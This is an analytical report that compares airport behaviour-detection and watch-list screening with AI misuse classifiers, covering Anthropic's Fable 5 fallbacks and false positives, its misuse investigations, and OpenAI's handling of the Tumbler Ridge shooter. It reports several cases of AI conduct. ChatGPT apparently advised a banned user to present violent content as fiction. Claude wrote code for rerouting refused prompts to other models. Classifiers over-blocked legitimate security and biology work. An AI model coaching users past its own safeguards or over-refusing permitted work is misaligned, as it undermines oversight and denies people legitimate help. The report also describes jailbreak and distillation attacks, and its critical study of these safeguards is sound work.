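In February 2013, TSA officials said that the Federal Air Marshal Service had passed 50 to 60 SPOT referrals to other agencies to investigate possible links to terrorism. These are the only cases in the records that might include true positives of the kind SPOT was looking for, but TSA was rarely, if ever, told how the investigations ended.

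The number is doubtful. TSA couldn't document it, and the air marshals didn't necessarily record why they had forwarded a case, so a suspected drug smuggler could look the same in the files as a suspected terrorist. TSA gave GAO three reports from 2011 as examples. In each, officers had referred passengers for their behaviour, and the passengers were found carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. The police interviewed them and let them fly. The reports went to a centre that investigates cash smuggling, and they don't record whether anyone seized the money.

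Without the results, TSA could not calculate SPOT's precision even for this small group, or learn which signs, if any, had led officers to the right people. An officer would have gone on working as before whether the person referred was a terrorist or a frightened tourist.

TSA had evidence that sharing records could help. In one case it described to GAO, a man twice tried to board a plane with a handgun, at two airports within two weeks, and each time talked his way out of trouble. Analysts noticed the pattern in a shared database, and police arrested him at home. The case is a good argument for keeping records, but it offers little support for behaviour detection because the gun gave him away. TSA also reported that two teams of SPOT officers had separately picked out the same "extremist" for questioning. That is closer to the programme's purpose, but one such case can't show that officers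 did better than random selection would have.

At the time, TSA wasn't using all the information it already had. When officers called the police about a passenger and no arrest followed, its operations centre was supposed to check the name against three databases. Two were the no-fly and selectee lists, which the passenger had already been checked against before the flight. TSA told GAO that nothing prevented it from searching the rest of the information it had. GAO later recorded that, by April 2012, TSA said it was doing so.

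### Sixteen people linked to plots

The best-known evidence against SPOT comes from GAO's 2010 audit, which looked at the travel of key people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots. At least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. They used eight airports, six of which TSA ranked among the ten at highest risk. One man who later pleaded guilty flew from Minneapolis in December 2007 to join militants in Somalia. Another, who also pleaded guilty, left Newark in August 2008 for terrorist training in Pakistan and later planned to attack the New York subway.

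The 23 occasions when the men went through checkpoints don't give a miss rate for SPOT, because nobody had a complete list of the times an officer could have caught someone. GAO couldn't confirm that any SPOT officers were at those checkpoints when the men went through. It also examined only flights leaving the United States, and it did not check the itineraries of all the more than 400 people convicted of terrorism-related offences since September 2001.

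Whether these trips should count as misses is also debatable. As far as anyone knows, the travellers were not planning to attack the planes they boarded. A man on his way to a training camp may have had little to fear from a metal detector and no reason to look afraid. But under TSA's own strategy, behaviour detection was supposed to find people with connections to terrorist networks, and these travellers fit that description.

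Even 23 real misses would be weak evidence about whether the method worked. In those years, officers referred about one passenger in 13,000. Suppose SPOT was 52 times better than random selection at finding terrorists, the highest figure from the 2011 trial. It would still have had about a 0.4% chance of flagging a terrorist on any one trip, and about a 91% chance of missing them on all 23. The cases are therefore consistent both with a useless programme and with one that performed as well as DHS ever claimed.

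GAO suggested it would be more useful to find checkpoint video of the travellers in these cases and see whether they had shown any of SPOT's signs. According to GAO, TSA studied the idea and reported in April 2012 that most checkpoints had too few suitably placed cameras and that the footage wasn't good enough to study behaviour.

### What Secure Flight did not measure

Secure Flight ought to be much easier to evaluate. It compares passengers with lists, so TSA could in principle look up the right answer for any passenger. The system became more complicated after its launch. After a man who was on no terrorist watch list tried to blow up a flight to the United States in December 2009, TSA added more lists of people to search thoroughly. In October 2013 it also began scoring the remaining passengers to choose some for the quicker PreCheck line.

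GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) found that TSA counted the matches the system made but did not regularly measure the ones it missed. For example, TSA knew how many people it had stopped because they were on the no-fly list, but not how many people on the list had boarded a plane. Officials said that misses were difficult to measure in real time. But TSA had tested the system before launch with made-up passengers and a made-up watch list, and it still reran old passenger data whenever it considered changing the matching rules. It could have used either method to measure misses regularly.

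The false-positive figure was also incomplete. It counted people wrongly matched to the no-fly and selectee lists, but not those wrongly matched to the newer high-risk lists. TSA was changing its procedures to collect the missing information.

Matching names is difficult. The system failed to recognise some members of one PreCheck list because they had booked under titles such as "Senator" and "the Honorable". That only kept them out of the quicker line, but a similar failure on the selectee list would let someone through with an ordinary search.

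When GAO asked for a list of known matching errors, TSA took more than six months to compile it. The list left out errors that TSA's own review board had discussed, and many of the descriptions were too vague to show whether the system was at fault. TSA had been dealing with errors one at a time. The board discussed them at 16 of its 51 meetings between March 2010 and August 2013, and sometimes changed the system as a result. But TSA had no running total that could show whether the system was getting better or worse.

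Screeners can also mishandle a correct match at the airport. Between May 2012 and February 2014, they made mistakes in applying Secure Flight's decisions, but TSA considered the number of mistakes too sensitive to publish. Its inspectors blamed many checkpoint failures on poor supervision, because checking documents is tedious and people begin to skip steps. Officials at five of the nine airports in the audit reviewed their own errors, but TSA had no system for finding common causes nationwide.

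The detection rates of the two stages multiply, as they do for two classifiers in a row. Nobody outside TSA could work out the combined rate, because TSA didn't measure the first rate and kept its data on the second rate secret.

From May 2012 to July 2013, TSA turned away 1,384 people after identity checks, including people who did not match their photographs or would not identify themselves. It could not know how many others had flown on forged documents, unless they came to its attention for some other reason.

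DHS accepted all of GAO's recommendations on Secure Flight, which were to investigate the causes of checkpoint errors, keep a proper record of matching errors and measure progress towards every goal. Even with better measurement, the system can be tested only on how well it finds people on a list, and the man who prompted the changes in 2010 wasn't on one.

### The argument from layers

DHS rejected the main recommendation, which was to limit SPOT's funding until TSA had valid evidence that the programme worked. DHS argued that SPOT was one of many layers of security, alongside document checks, metal detectors, body scanners and X-ray machines, and that weakening one layer might harm the others. It added that nearly all the money went on pay, so a cut would mean fewer officers.

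No single layer of security has to be good on its own if the layers fail in different ways. An officer watching the queue, for example, might notice someone who was studying the checkpoint but carrying nothing a machine would detect. But this argument would justify any layer unless somebody measures what each one adds.

GAO replied that TSA had never compared behaviour detection with its other methods, so nobody knew how losing SPOT would affect overall security. It added that the layers of security already varied between airports, and that TSA had dropped equipment before when it proved unnecessary or ineffective. TSA had nevertheless proposed adding 584 officers at smaller airports, at about $42 million a year, to make up for gaps in physical screening, on the assumption that the officers were effective.

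In 2010, GAO recommended a cost-benefit analysis comparing SPOT with alternatives such as random screening. TSA said in August 2013 that it planned to do one but hadn't started, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

TSA then scaled back SPOT, shortening its list of signs and reducing the number of behaviour detection officers. In 2017 it ended the specialist post and made behaviour detection part of ordinary screeners' work. Secure Flight, by contrast, still checks every airline passenger in the country.

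## What operating figures for AI classifiers show

AI developers also keep operating records, and the fullest published set concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic has reported how often the model's classifiers trigger a fallback to an older model and how much it has since reduced those fallbacks. The figures are good evidence that ordinary users now encounter the classifiers less often, but much weaker evidence of how much misuse the classifiers catch, because most of the figures count flags or harmless requests.

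| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Less than 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered |
| 30 June | Over 99% | Uses of one reported jailbreak that a new classifier blocked |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, in the company's testing |
| 1 September | 60% fewer | Harmless cybersecurity requests blocked |
| 1 September | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |

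### Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions

At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to Claude Opus 4.8, as Anthropic had intended. Silicon Canals reported that the model couldn't explain what a prion is without this fallback. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reported that the question "What is protein?" also triggered it, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

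Yet Anthropic put the average fallback rate at less than 5% of sessions. Both can be true if few sessions touch on biology or security. Suppose 4% of users work in those fields and hit a fallback in every session, while everyone else hits one in 1% of sessions. If they all use the model equally often, the average is 4.96%.

Security professionals reported this kind of trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains them, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work such as incident response and basic forensics. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took 5% to be the false positive rate and said legitimate prompts, including some that mentioned CVEs (the catalogue numbers of known software flaws), had triggered the safeguards significantly more often than that. But 5% is the ceiling on the average flag rate across all users, so a much higher rate for one security team doesn't contradict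 it.

The share of sessions flagged also depends on how long sessions are. If every session has 50 exchanges, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, 4.9% of sessions will contain at least one flag. If every session had only one exchange, the same session rate would mean that the classifiers flagged 4.9% of exchanges, 49 times as many. The launch figure therefore can't be compared with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's two-stage classifier flagged in its December 2025 test. It also counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with fifty. Some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*, which is worse than getting a weaker answer.

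Precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers flagged 5% of sessions, at most one flagged session in 500 would be dangerous, even if the classifiers caught every dangerous session.

### What the safety margin contains

Fable 5's safety margin consists of the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway. The clearest account of what falls into this margin covers the cybersecurity classifiers, for which Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

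Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use requests include penetration testing and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Security professionals do this work every day, but it looks the same as an attack. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block both prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests. Low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, are more often defensive, and Anthropic expects to allow many of them while blocking "a large fraction". The classifiers are meant to allow benign requests, such as debugging, but they block some of them.

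The margin consists of the blocked requests in the last two categories. It is meant to catch dangerous requests that the classifier has scored slightly too low. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that a wide margin also protects against many jailbreaks, because they get an attacker only slightly past the classifier's boundary, where the answers are probably harmless anyway.

These categories affect what Anthropic counts as a mistake. A penetration tester working with a client's permission and a virologist working on a vaccine are both harmless, so blocking either is a false positive as this report uses the term. Anthropic doesn't count these blocks as false positives, because the classifier worked as the company intended. When the company announces fewer false positives, it therefore mainly means fewer mistaken blocks for students, patients and programmers. The improvement for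 professional researchers may be much smaller.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scale could help the companies compare the attacks that get past their safeguards, but it doesn't measure how many harmless requests a classifier blocks, so a developer could do well on it by blocking almost everything.

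### Why Anthropic started broad

The company's main reason is the harm that missed misuse could cause. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and the company judged that misuse in this field could be catastrophic. The other reason is that, according to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

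The company is partly responsible for the second reason, since it chose the release date and had a commercial interest in an early one. But a delay would have kept the whole model from everyone, while the broad classifier kept part of it from a minority of users, who still got answers from Opus 4.8. Launching with the broad classifier is therefore fairly easy to defend as a temporary measure, but harder to defend for professional biologists, whose access has stayed restricted.

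Anthropic widened one of the classifiers soon after launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique, the government lifted the controls, and the model returned on 1 July.

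The new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic said that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The company did not say how many more. It also said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so accepting more false flags can't have added much protection against this technique. Earlier in June, when Anthropic made its previously hidden limits on AI research visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined those classifiers.

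### The August revision

The biology classifier, like the research versions Anthropic tested earlier, works from a written "constitution" of rules. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

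In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology became much more likely to get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, but by then the fallback model was Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8. A flagged biology question therefore got a better answer than it would have in June, which a count of fallbacks doesn't measure.

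Three weeks later, Anthropic described the same change differently, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That can be a much smaller reduction than an 85% cut in all fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, 700 on elementary questions and 300 on professional research. Cutting all fallbacks by 85% would leave 150, so at least half of the professional requests would no longer trigger one. Cutting only the elementary fallbacks by 85% would leave 105 of those and all 300 professional ones, an overall drop of about 60%.

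Neither version shows how the detection rate changed. A classifier that blocks almost every biology question will catch almost every dangerous one that it recognises as biology, so the August update could lower the detection rate much more than it could raise it. Suppose 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous, and the launch classifier flagged 900,000 requests, including 99 of the dangerous ones. An 85% cut would leave 135,000 flags. If the new classifier caught only 60 dangerous requests instead of 99, that total would change by just 39, too few to notice.

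On these invented figures, the launch classifier's likelihood ratio among biology requests was 1.1, slightly worse than the 1.2 for people trying to spot liars. It recognised biology well but barely distinguished dangerous biology requests from the rest. With the detection rate unchanged, the August version would have a ratio of about 7. If it missed 40 of the 100 dangerous requests, its ratio would still be about 4. So a retrained classifier can be much better at telling the two kinds of request apart and still let many more dangerous ones through.

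Anthropic's check on harmful requests makes a fall that large unlikely, at least for requests like those it tested. But "generally" could mean 99% or 85%, and for biological weapons that difference matters more than how many students get a weaker answer.

### Two cuts of 60% in cybersecurity

With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. It also told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, a figure that covers both correct and mistaken interventions. If both figures describe the same traffic, then either nearly all interventions had been false positives or the correct ones also fell by about 60%. The first is plausible because real attackers are rare, but the figures alone can't rule out the second.

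Part of the fall came from a policy change. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but still not to write exploits for them. Letting through requests that the company had deliberately blocked reduces the number of flags without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) permits the model to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all that an attacker can get.

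The two documents may also use different baselines. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, while the announcement compares it with the "previous" safeguards, which could mean those in force after the July classifier had increased the number of false flags. If that classifier had increased false flags by half, a 60% cut from the higher level would be a 40% cut from the launch level.

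To measure how its safeguards affect defenders, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions, then checked how many of them each set of safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards would block significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking.

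Using real sessions makes this a better test than invented examples would be. Its main weakness is that the grader sees only the conversation, so it will mistake an attacker who convincingly poses as a defender for a real one. If a classifier correctly blocks that attacker, the test will count the block as a false positive. A company that tuned its classifier to do well on this test could end up making it more likely to allow attackers with convincing cover stories.

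Comparing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, also gives a rough measure of how much the remaining blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic notes that fallbacks probably lowered Fable's scores. Some of the gap could be chance, and some of the affected tasks may be security work that the company means to divert. Still, a user told that most sessions are unaffected would expect a loss smaller than about five points.

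By the time Fable 5.2 followed in November, Anthropic had expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can use Mythos instead.

### A perfect score on the company's own test

The system card does include a detection rate for cybersecurity. Anthropic tested the classifiers on harmful examples from every category it wants to block, and Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test. This means they flagged nearly all of the examples, so the test can no longer separate a good classifier from a better one. Anthropic has therefore shown that false positives in cybersecurity fell without an obvious fall in detection.

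A classifier that flags all 300 examples in a test could still miss up to 1% of similar requests, and the result puts no limit on its miss rate for different kinds of requests. To test for deliberate evasion, Anthropic attacked the safeguards itself, paid two outside organisations to do the same, and had the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks. It found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category. The system card describes jailbreaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

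Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of the forbidden requests to find flaws in compiled programs. Sonnet 5 blocks defensive coding less often than Fable 5.1 does, so it would have looked like one of the best models on a chart of false positives alone.

### Five biology investigations

The strongest candidates for true positives are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five investigations of biological research that could also help a weapons programme. The company doesn't claim that any of the researchers meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

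Only the first investigation is known to have started with a classifier. In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. They seemed to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and that combination led Anthropic to look further. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

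In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so the exchanges all took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

In the other three cases, the classifiers did little or nothing. A customer of one reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The remaining two researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The FOX Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* therefore fits the first two cases much better than these three.

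Anthropic says that its classifier allowed the toxin work by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably judge an expert's intentions and that only verified users should get the strongest biological capabilities. The orthopoxvirus case raises another problem, because Opus 5 is also the model that answers when Fable's biology classifier triggers a fallback. A fallback protects only against what the second model can't do, so it protects less each time the company replaces that model with a more capable one.

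Anthropic judged the cases worrying based on the research itself, the institutions behind it and the researchers' attempts to hide. The attempts to hide are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone in a country where Claude is unavailable has to disguise their location to use it. An ordinary botanist there would use the same proxies. Concealment helps to distinguish dangerous users only if they conceal more than other users in the same country do. One of the toxin researchers did, by asking Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports, although a confidentiality rule could also explain that request.

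Anthropic also argues that open malice is often a sign of an amateur, because sophisticated actors make their work look beneficial. It cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, in which most of the scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research. This history is a good reason not to take a stated purpose at face value. But if guilty users can look innocent, the company needs evidence other than appearance to clear anyone. Laboratory visits might provide it, but an AI company can't make them.

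Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions. These bans, like an arrest on an old warrant after a SPOT referral, are not evidence of the threat that made the cases worth reporting. Both bans date from May, so the accounts are presumably among the 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic gives one rough indication of precision. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science". At most 17 can therefore have had notable dual-use potential, and Anthropic does not say that any was weapons work. The search also covered users already selected for their institutions, among whom the base rate should be far higher than in ordinary traffic.

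The first case also shows why a fall in flags may not mean a fall in misuse. The platform's operator returned within days of the ban and changed the service to send sensitive biology prompts to other companies' models. The software included a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The diverted prompts no longer reach Anthropic's classifiers, so the number of flags falls while the research continues elsewhere.

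### Misuse that got through

The September report is also one of the few places where a developer describes misuse it missed. Over two weeks in April 2026, a studio used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages on dating apps that claimed to be fully human. It used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 real people. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception, so a classifier that judged exchanges one at a time would have had little to flag.

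Another case involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. An AI lab that wanted Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting it. The safeguards rejected the vast majority. The lab then launched a larger attack using the tricks that had worked. Even a 99% rejection rate in the test would have left the lab with about 120 working methods.

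Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate a miss rate, just as the 16 travellers linked to terrorist plots couldn't be used to estimate one for SPOT. The cases do show that safeguards that look only at single requests can fail to stop large operations for weeks.

Only one case of misuse in the report, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos. The classifiers may be part of the reason, but Fable had been available to the public for only about two months of the period covered. People who wanted help with an attack could also use the less heavily guarded Opus models, as many in the report did. The report also includes only misuse that Anthropic found.

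## Human review and reports to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

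The software flagged the right person almost eight months early. The failure in June 2025 came afterward, in the part of the process that people run.

### From the flag to the attack

In a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account (O’Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, the company decided that she had broken the rules but did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

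*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some of the company's safety staff wanted to alert the police. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the reviewers judged the account correctly, and better reviewers would not have changed the outcome.

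Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary admits that the company found this account only after the killer's name became public. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones who has read large parts of both accounts, reports that Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT what had happened to the first one. The chatbot explained the flag and suggested presenting violent content as fiction.

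Follman has asked OpenAI whether it ever flagged the second account, and the company has declined to answer. If OpenAI did flag it, then review failed twice, and if not, the classifier missed someone it had flagged before.

OpenAI has defended the chatbot's behaviour in court. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures offer some defence of the model's answers but a poor defence of the monitoring, because 1,800 refusals to one person are a warning sign that software can easily count.

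### The old rule and the new one

According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's earlier policy allowed reviewers to contact the police about an imminent threat to someone else, but the company did not automatically report users who talked about suicide, out of respect for their privacy.

Van Rootselaar attacked almost eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who saw no imminent plan in June 2025 may have applied the rule correctly. But requiring a threat to be "imminent" made the rule poorly suited to people who brood for months before attacking.

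O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time to be reported. OpenAI said that under the new rule it would report the account it banned in June 2025, but it already knew the outcome of that case when it said so. Its statement doesn't show how many harmless users the new rule also covers.

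O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that the criteria had begun to change before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have rechecked accounts it had recently banned for violence against the new criteria. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. She does promise direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated system.

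### Regulators and courts

Within two weeks of the attack, news reports, including Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), revealed that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account. By then OpenAI had contacted the RCMP, which confirmed this in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

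British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and the details of its dealings with Van Rootselaar. According to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered it to produce the information in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court.

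Victims and their families are suing OpenAI in California. Witnesses announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for these lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation. British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in the province because they concern its police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws. Bot Mutiny reports that on 7 December OpenAI also argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police.

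Four days earlier, a federal judge had refused to seal all of Van Rootselaar's conversations, allowing only narrow redactions, for example of instructions for making weapons. The two sides are still negotiating over the complete logs, which may show whether the first account contained anything a reviewer should have recognised as a plan.

### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made over 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many reports led to arrests or charges. OpenAI did claim that the reports were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't listed the figures it will include.

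For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 200 is a small number. If OpenAI had 500 million users, it would have reported one in 2.5 million that quarter. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. A report about future violence requires a reviewer to make a prediction, whereas an illegal image is already an offence.

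It can be hard to say whether the forecast was right even when the outcome is public. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man in Florida who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The woman told police that he had been harassing her by phone and message since the break-up, according to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the court records. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026).

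The report led police to a stalker, but nobody can know whether it prevented a murder. A guilty plea to stalking is a substitute for that outcome, though a much closer one than the old warrants and drunkenness that followed SPOT's police referrals.

A Brazilian case is less clear. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. He spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only one side of the conversation. It is hard to tell a plan from a story that the user and the chatbot were making up together without seeing both sides.

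### What one case can prove

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a correct flag can fail at the next stage, and that a ban doesn't necessarily keep a dangerous user off the service. But it involves a single account and is widely known because of how it ended, so it can't show where OpenAI should set its threshold for calling the police.

Suppose OpenAI banned 100 accounts that summer for conversations as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, and only Van Rootselaar went on to attack anyone. The risk from such an account was then one in 100, and most people would probably want the police to hear about all of them. If OpenAI banned 50,000, the risk was one in 50,000, and the same policy would have meant 50,000 reports to find one attacker. Nobody can tell from the shooting alone which case is closer to the truth. Only OpenAI can count the similar bans, and it would need help from the police to learn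 what the users went on to do.

The case also does not prove that a call to the police would have worked. The province's filing says that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", and perhaps it could have, but the local police already knew of Van Rootselaar. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that officers had gone to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also made a game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and posted about guns on Reddit. OpenAI's information might have led an officer to connect these things, or the police might have filed it without acting.

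### How a lower threshold changes the numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in one year OpenAI's reviewers read 10,000 accounts containing alarming talk of violence, and that 20 of the account holders will attack someone unless the police intervene. The reviewers rank the accounts by how dangerous they look. Under a strict rule they report the top 200 to the police, and under a looser rule they report the top 2,000. The police visit half of the people reported, and a visit to a future attacker prevents the attack half the time.

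| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the police | 200 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers reported | 8 | 16 |
| Future attackers not reported | 12 | 4 |
| Harmless people reported | 192 | 1,984 |
| Wrongful visits | 96 | 992 |
| Attacks prevented | 2 | 4 |

The looser rule prevents two more attacks and causes 896 more wrongful visits, or 448 for each extra attack prevented. If a visit is a short conversation on the doorstep and an attack might kill eight people, that seems worthwhile compared with almost any other use of police time. The choice is harder if some visits end with armed officers in a frightened person's bedroom.

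The answer also depends on how many of the 10,000 are future attackers, which nobody knows. If there were 2 instead of 20, and the detection rates stayed the same, there would be about 4,500 wrongful visits for each extra attack prevented.

Limited police time could reverse the result. Suppose the police can make only 100 visits a year and choose at random among the people OpenAI reports. They would still prevent two attacks under the strict rule, but under the looser rule they would visit 0.8 future attackers on average and prevent 0.4 attacks, because the better leads would be mixed in with weaker ones. OpenAI could avoid much of this loss by telling the police which reports worry it most.

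### The arguments for and against reporting more

Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, argues that the conversation was "so alarming that it triggered an internal review". The review is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI says trained staff assess every account its software flags. Sharma's better argument is the alleged recommendation to call the RCMP. When people who read such material for a living think a case stands out, danger is much more likely than when software alone flags it.

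OpenAI told the court that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision about a student who told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did. Justice Mathew Tobriner accepted that therapists can't predict violence reliably, but held that the lives warnings might save justify giving some unnecessary ones.

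Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that the duty would discourage people from seeking treatment or speaking openly in it, and so increase violence. He also argued that therapists overpredict violence, so more harmless patients would end up in hospital against their will. In this case, the therapist had alerted the campus police, but officers questioned the student, found him rational and let him go.

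Clark's first point also applies to chatbots. Someone who fears a report can say nothing or switch to another company's model. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar complained about its safety updates in late 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Clark's second point resembles Jonas and Harper's objection to terrorist data mining. O'Leary likewise stresses the privacy of the "vast majority" who use ChatGPT responsibly.

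A company's threshold for reporting threats to the police may be lower when its own people are at risk. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave San Francisco police the identities of users behind five threats against its own staff or offices, even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Any employer might do the same, and a named target makes the decision easier. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

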